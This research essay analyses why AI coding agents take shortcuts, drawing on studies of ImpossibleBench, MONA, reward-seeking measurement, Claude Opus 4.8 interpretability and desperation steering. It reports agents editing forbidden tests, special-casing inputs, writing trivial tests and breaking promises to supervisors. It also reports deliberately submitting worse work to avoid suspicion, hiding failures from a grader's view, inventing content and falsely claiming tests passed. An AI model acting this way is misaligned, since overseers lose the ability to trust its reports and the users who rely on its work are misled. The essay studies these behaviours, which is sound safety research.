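Some of the evidence fits this claim. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the cheating episodes from models whose reasoning was visible. In a typical rationale, the agent said that checking a metadata folder would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs". Such statements may not reveal the real cause, but they mention effort directly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder also favoured a simple way to cheat. More than 79% of their successful cheats on the conflicting bug-fixing tasks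 consisted of modifying the tests, although the instructions forbade it.

GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more elaborate ways on the same tasks. They used four methods, each in more than 14% of their successful cheats: editing tests, special-casing inputs, keeping a hidden record of earlier calls, and changing how the program compares values. When one test required an error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a class whose values counted as equal to any string. In another case, o3 changed a comparison so that it gave a different result after the program had sorted the items. Changing one line of the test would have been shorter in both cases.

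A defender of the pass-the-check version can say that the ban on editing tests made that route less likely to be accepted, so the workaround became the shortest acceptable one. This is reasonable, but the same argument could be adapted to almost any choice of cheat, so it needs a separate test, such as lifting the ban and seeing whether GPT-5 and o3 switch to editing the tests. If they kept writing elaborate workarounds, least effort would not explain even their choice of cheat.

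Making the tests read-only is a partial version of this experiment, because it blocks the easiest way to cheat but leaves harder ones available. Zhong and colleagues found that it was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests. The model could have switched to special-casing but tended not to, which might suggest that it cheats mainly when cheating is easy. However, the researchers enforced the restriction by undoing any changes to the tests before scoring, so in some runs the model may have edited the tests and failed anyway. If so, the lower cheating rate is weak evidence of how much work the model would do.

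## Telling low effort apart from rival motives

An agent that stops early may be saving effort, or it may have guessed that the grader will accept the work as it stands. The result can look the same either way. To tell the motives apart, researchers have read agents' reasoning, measured activity inside the models, and changed what a model believes or how it processes a task.

### Easy tests without a loophole

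The agent in Fu's account stopped before finishing the task, once its code had passed a few easy but real tests that the agent had written itself. A search for cheating would have caught nothing, because the agent didn't hardcode expected values, rewrite test assertions or tamper with the reward. Fu therefore calls the cause reward seeking, not reward hacking.

The agent could probably have done more. According to Fu, better training examples or a crude loop that forces the agent to continue can improve the results a lot. Fu also reports that the problem tends to get worse as models become more capable, whereas it should ease if inability were the cause. These are one practitioner's observations, and Fu gives no counts.

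An experiment at Google DeepMind produced something similar. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had a Gemini 1.5 Flash model write tests for a small Python problem and then write code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The score for the code depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code. The agent was already good at such problems, so its prompt described it as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement in training.

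With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, such as sets whose tests all have the same right answer. In Fu's example, the test checks that an empty list gives an empty list, and the function returns an empty list for any input. The agent's measured reward rose during training, but its code did badly on held-out tests.

The researchers also trained agents with a method called MONA, which rewards each step only for its own score, so writing the tests earned no credit when later code passed them. These agents also tried writing easy tests during training but didn't learn to do it, and their code did better on the held-out tests. The agents trained the ordinary way had therefore learned to write easy tests because of the reward at the next step.

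The penalty for long code applied under both MONA and ordinary training. If it had produced a general tendency to do less work, the MONA agents should have written easy tests too. This is only weak evidence against premise 2, because the penalty was small. Ordinary training also passed the penalty's effect back to the test-writing step, so the penalty may have contributed a little to the easy tests.

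Both cases fit the pass-the-check version of the low-effort explanation, since a little work satisfied the tests that the agent expected or had written. They also fit reward seeking, since the agent did what the grader would reward. Fu's case is better evidence of reward seeking because the agent's reasoning mentioned the evaluation. The agents in the DeepMind experiment may have had no concept of a grader, and training may have reinforced writing easy tests because doing so led to higher scores.

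However, reward seeking alone doesn't explain why an agent stops. Suppose an agent has handled the ordinary cases and could use another 20,000 tokens to work on the edge cases. It estimates a 90% chance that the hidden tests are shallow, in which case its code already passes. If the tests are thorough, the code will fail unless the agent does the extra work. Continuing raises its chance of passing from 90% to 100%, so an agent that ignores effort continues, while one that will settle for 90% stops.

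Fu's early stops are therefore some of the better evidence that effort matters. But the agent may instead have judged that more edits could break working code or that a longer run could hit a limit. It may also have learned to end the task whenever tests pass. One way to test for low effort would be to tell the agent that the grader gives higher marks for better work and that it is far from any limit on the run. An agent that only sought reward should then keep improving the work, while one that was saving effort might still stop at the pass mark.

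### Measuring reward seeking

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have measured reward seeking by changing what models believe about their graders (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They treat reward seeking as a matter of degree and count a monitor in ordinary use as a grader. Their definition excludes models that have only learned a habit that scores well.

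A model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. The researchers therefore created conflicts between the two. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer loops. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers compared how often they used comprehensions:

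`gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them`

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users. If a model favors comprehensions because they are shorter, that preference raises both rates and largely cancels out of the gap. The researchers also tested single against double quotation marks, where neither choice takes more work, and two styles of error handling. Other pairs of copies replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law.

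The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because models can recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. One model given such a prompt chose the users' preference on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-only training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly over every other party, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on 133 exercises that the model solved as an agent. The evidence is therefore weaker in one of the settings closest to a coding agent's work, possibly because the model recalled the documents less often there.

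Another experiment set the grader's preference against honesty. To finish a coding task, the model needed administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, but it could get them only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. It could either break the promise or report that it could not finish.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
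|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late checkpoint's choice depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The researchers found the same pattern in a task where the model could falsify a report.

Breaking the promise probably took more work than keeping it, because it meant doing the coding task instead of writing a short message. The pure version of the low-effort explanation would therefore predict that the model keeps its promise, whatever the grader rewards. The pass-the-check version can explain why the model broke it, because a report of failure would not pass a grader that rewards completion.

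Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the test files. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points to 86 in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than that one trick.

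The main results come from one training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Adding the false beliefs also required further training, which could have changed the models in other ways. Still, the choice of quotation marks is good evidence that an agent can follow a grader even when doing so saves no effort.

The method doesn't rule out low effort as an explanation, because an agent that does the least work that will pass also needs information about what its grader accepts.

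### What Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning and activations reveal

Anthropic used another model to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, and reviewed the results. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent. In some, it decided what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, much like the agent Fu describes. In others, it gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. It also sometimes worked out the scoring formula by trying different functions against a known baseline score, extra work that a low-effort agent would have little reason to do.

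Thinking about the grader doesn't always lead to worse work. An early version of the model once listed what the grader would probably check while preparing a social media post for a business. One item was that the post contained no hashtags, which the user had also asked for. Anthropic was still concerned that the model seemed to put looking successful ahead of being successful, which is close to Greenblatt's account. Anthropic found no clear cases of the final model reasoning this openly about a grader, and that model also did better than its predecessors on the diligence tests.

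Some reward seeking probably doesn't show up in a model's written reasoning. On evaluations designed to provoke reward seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least some cases, the models acted on the grader's likely preferences without mentioning the grader.

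Anthropic looked for unspoken reasoning in Opus 4.8 with a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short descriptions. It sampled 50 points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes, and a Claude model judged whether the descriptions concerned a grader. Around 5% of episodes showed signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic calls the method preliminary and doesn't trust it to give precise rates. The true rate could be higher because the tool examined only a small part of each episode.

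The 5% figure includes any unprompted, unspoken awareness of a grader, whereas the 0.1% figure covers only reasoning that departed from the task's intent. In a separate count, 0.5% of all episodes seemed to involve gaming the grader, but these include episodes where the prompt had mentioned grading. None of these figures measures how often awareness of a grader led the model to stop early.

A model's internal activity can sometimes rule out an honest mistake. In one case, a user asked for a description of a missing image, and the model made one up. The model never mentioned the missing image in its reasoning, but a pattern of activity associated with missing attachments was present, so it had apparently detected the problem. This does not show why it invented a description instead of reporting the missing image.

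The evidence about early stopping is more limited. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it stopped early, asked unnecessary questions and told users to go to bed. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview review a draft of its findings, with access to many internal discussions. Claude Mythos Preview wrote that Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped early and presented this as a principled limitation, with "reported interpretability evidence suggesting awareness of the shortcut". This is a model's summary of internal discussions, not a published result. Even if the evidence is sound, an agent that knows it is taking a shortcut could be doing so to save effort or because it expects the grader to accept the result.

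### Does suspecting a test make an agent do less?

Fu argues that an agent is more likely to quit early if it suspects that it is in an evaluation with only a shallow check. In one of Fu's examples, which Cursor recorded, an agent could not reproduce a bug from 2019 because its copy of the software already contained the fix. The agent concluded that it was probably being tested and looked for the existing fix instead of writing one. This example shows that suspecting a test can change an agent's approach, but it doesn't show that the agent stops sooner, and Fu doesn't measure whether it does.

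An experiment by Anthropic on an earlier version of Opus 4.8 points tentatively in the other direction. Researchers used a technique called steering to weaken patterns of internal activity related to testing or monitoring while the model worked through 200 simulated scenarios. The model then mentioned being tested less often, but it deceived users and left out important information more often. In the scenarios with the largest changes, it often noticed a problem while reasoning and then ignored it in its answer. Anthropic suggests that awareness of being evaluated may modestly increase honesty and thoroughness.

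However, steering also made the model's output worse. Weakening unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it, had similar but smaller effects on behaviour. Some of the omissions could therefore have come from general damage to the model rather than a weaker suspicion of being tested.

Fu and Anthropic could both be right, because an agent can suspect it is being tested without knowing what the test rewards. An agent that expects three simple unit tests has little reason to handle edge cases, while one that expects a reviewer to check its honesty has good reason to report every problem. The o3 results support this reading, since the late checkpoint kept its promise far more often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

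The documents that Højmark and colleagues used could test Fu's claim directly. One copy of an agent would learn that graders run only a few simple tests, and another would learn that graders check edge cases thoroughly. If Fu is right, the first copy should stop sooner on the same tasks. But that result would fit both the pass-the-check version and reward seeking. Telling them apart would again require making the honest work longer without making it less likely to succeed.

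Suspicion of an evaluation may also be too rare to explain many early stops in ordinary use. Fu cites OpenAI's estimates that such suspicion arises in about 10% of representative conversations with GPT-5 and about 4% with GPT-5.1. But these figures don't limit how often the pass-the-check version could apply, because an agent can guess what a user will accept without suspecting an evaluation.

### Desperation

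An agent might also take shortcuts because a task is going badly. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions, including one labeled "desperation". The label doesn't imply that the model feels anything. According to InfoQ (2026), strengthening this pattern made the model more likely to take shortcuts in coding tasks, while strengthening one associated with calm made it less likely to. The internal signals did not always show in the model's text.

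The Decoder describes one of the tasks, in which Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an unrealistically short time limit. No legitimate solution could pass the tests, though a trick could. The desperation signal rose steadily as Claude's attempts failed.

*Breaking Bad* provides a clearer comparison with low effort. Its researchers had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no examples of cheating, and used the difference in internal activity to define a pattern they call "task badness". In Qwen3.6-27B, words such as "unable" and "can only" are closely associated with this pattern. The pattern grew stronger when the researchers told the models that a fix had failed more times, but it did not strengthen in the same way when they increased the number of seconds the tests had taken.

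On the impossible task where Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, moderately weakening the pattern cut the rate to 39%. The model still identified the contradiction between the tests, but in the runs where it did not cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit. On another task, strengthening the pattern raised cheating from 41% to 87%, and the model stopped submitting honest fixes sooner.

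The researchers built the steering pattern from stories about failure, not about hard work. A response to failure is therefore a simpler explanation of steering's effect than a change in the model's willingness to work, which a defender of the low-effort explanation could propose. More extreme steering reduced cheating to zero, but that result was misleading because in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

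The link is stronger in some models than in others. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was equally high in runs that cheated and runs that failed honestly. Even in Qwen, 73% of the runs without cheating reached the signal level at which other runs cheated. Repeated failure seems to make cheating more likely in some models, but not inevitable.

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* speculates that training could strengthen this response even when no cheat earns a reward. On training tasks near the limit of a model's ability, the desperation pattern may often be active before an honest success, and rewarding the success could strengthen the pattern too. The post also suggests that models may learn to admit being stuck on short tasks but not on long ones. This would explain why an agent keeps searching for a cheat long after stopping would have saved work, but not why Fu's early stops occur.

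### Hiding the shortcut

If an agent also recognises that people would disapprove of a shortcut, we would expect it to sometimes do extra work to hide the shortcut. The low-effort explanation predicts this extra work only where the grader would otherwise reject the result.

Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Low effort doesn't explain this, since submitting the correct answers would have been simpler. A simple attempt to get the highest score doesn't explain it either, since the model apparently gave up some of its score to avoid discovery. The model could still have been seeking reward if it expected a reviewer to reject a suspicious result.

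The motive is less clear when Opus 4.8 manipulated what a grader saw in order to stop working. Anthropic explains that the grader read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and sent the agent back to work if it found failing tests. The agent planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough passing output to push the earlier failures outside those 400 kilobytes. This used extra tokens, but it may have been less work than fixing the code. The agent had also reasoned that the grader was wrong to reject its solution. Its reasoning shows the plan, but not whether its main aim was to save effort, get the work accepted or avoid fixes it considered unnecessary.

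A better test would vary who can see the agent's work. If an agent hid a shortcut from an observer who had no influence on whether the work passed, an expectation of disapproval would explain the hiding better than low effort would. Many omissions don't fit that explanation because they aren't hidden, as with GPT-4's placeholders in 2023.

### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out a prediction that would help distinguish each explanation, along with the evidence for and against it.

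| Explanation | Distinct prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, pure version | The agent does less work even when the grader rewards more | Placeholders and unread files fit, but o3's promise-breaking does not |
| Low effort, pass-the-check version | With the same beliefs about the grader, the agent switches to whichever acceptable route takes less work | Fu's early stops fit, but no experiment has isolated effort |
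| Inability | The agent takes shortcuts only when it cannot do the work honestly | Cheating often follows failed attempts, but o3 solved Thaman's log-search task honestly once it could no longer copy the answers |
| Reward seeking | The agent follows the grader's preferences even when this saves no work | Højmark and colleagues found this in o3 checkpoints and in models trained to cheat |
| Desperation | Shortcuts follow repeated failure and become rarer when steering weakens the internal response to it | Steering changed cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen, but the signal did not separate cheating from honest failure in GPT-OSS |
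| Awareness of disapproval | The agent does extra work to hide a shortcut, even from people who cannot reject the result | The Mythos Preview case fits, but so does reward seeking |
| Evaluation awareness | The agent works differently when it suspects a test, even if the task is the same | Anthropic's steering results suggest more thorough work under suspicion, but steering also degraded the output |
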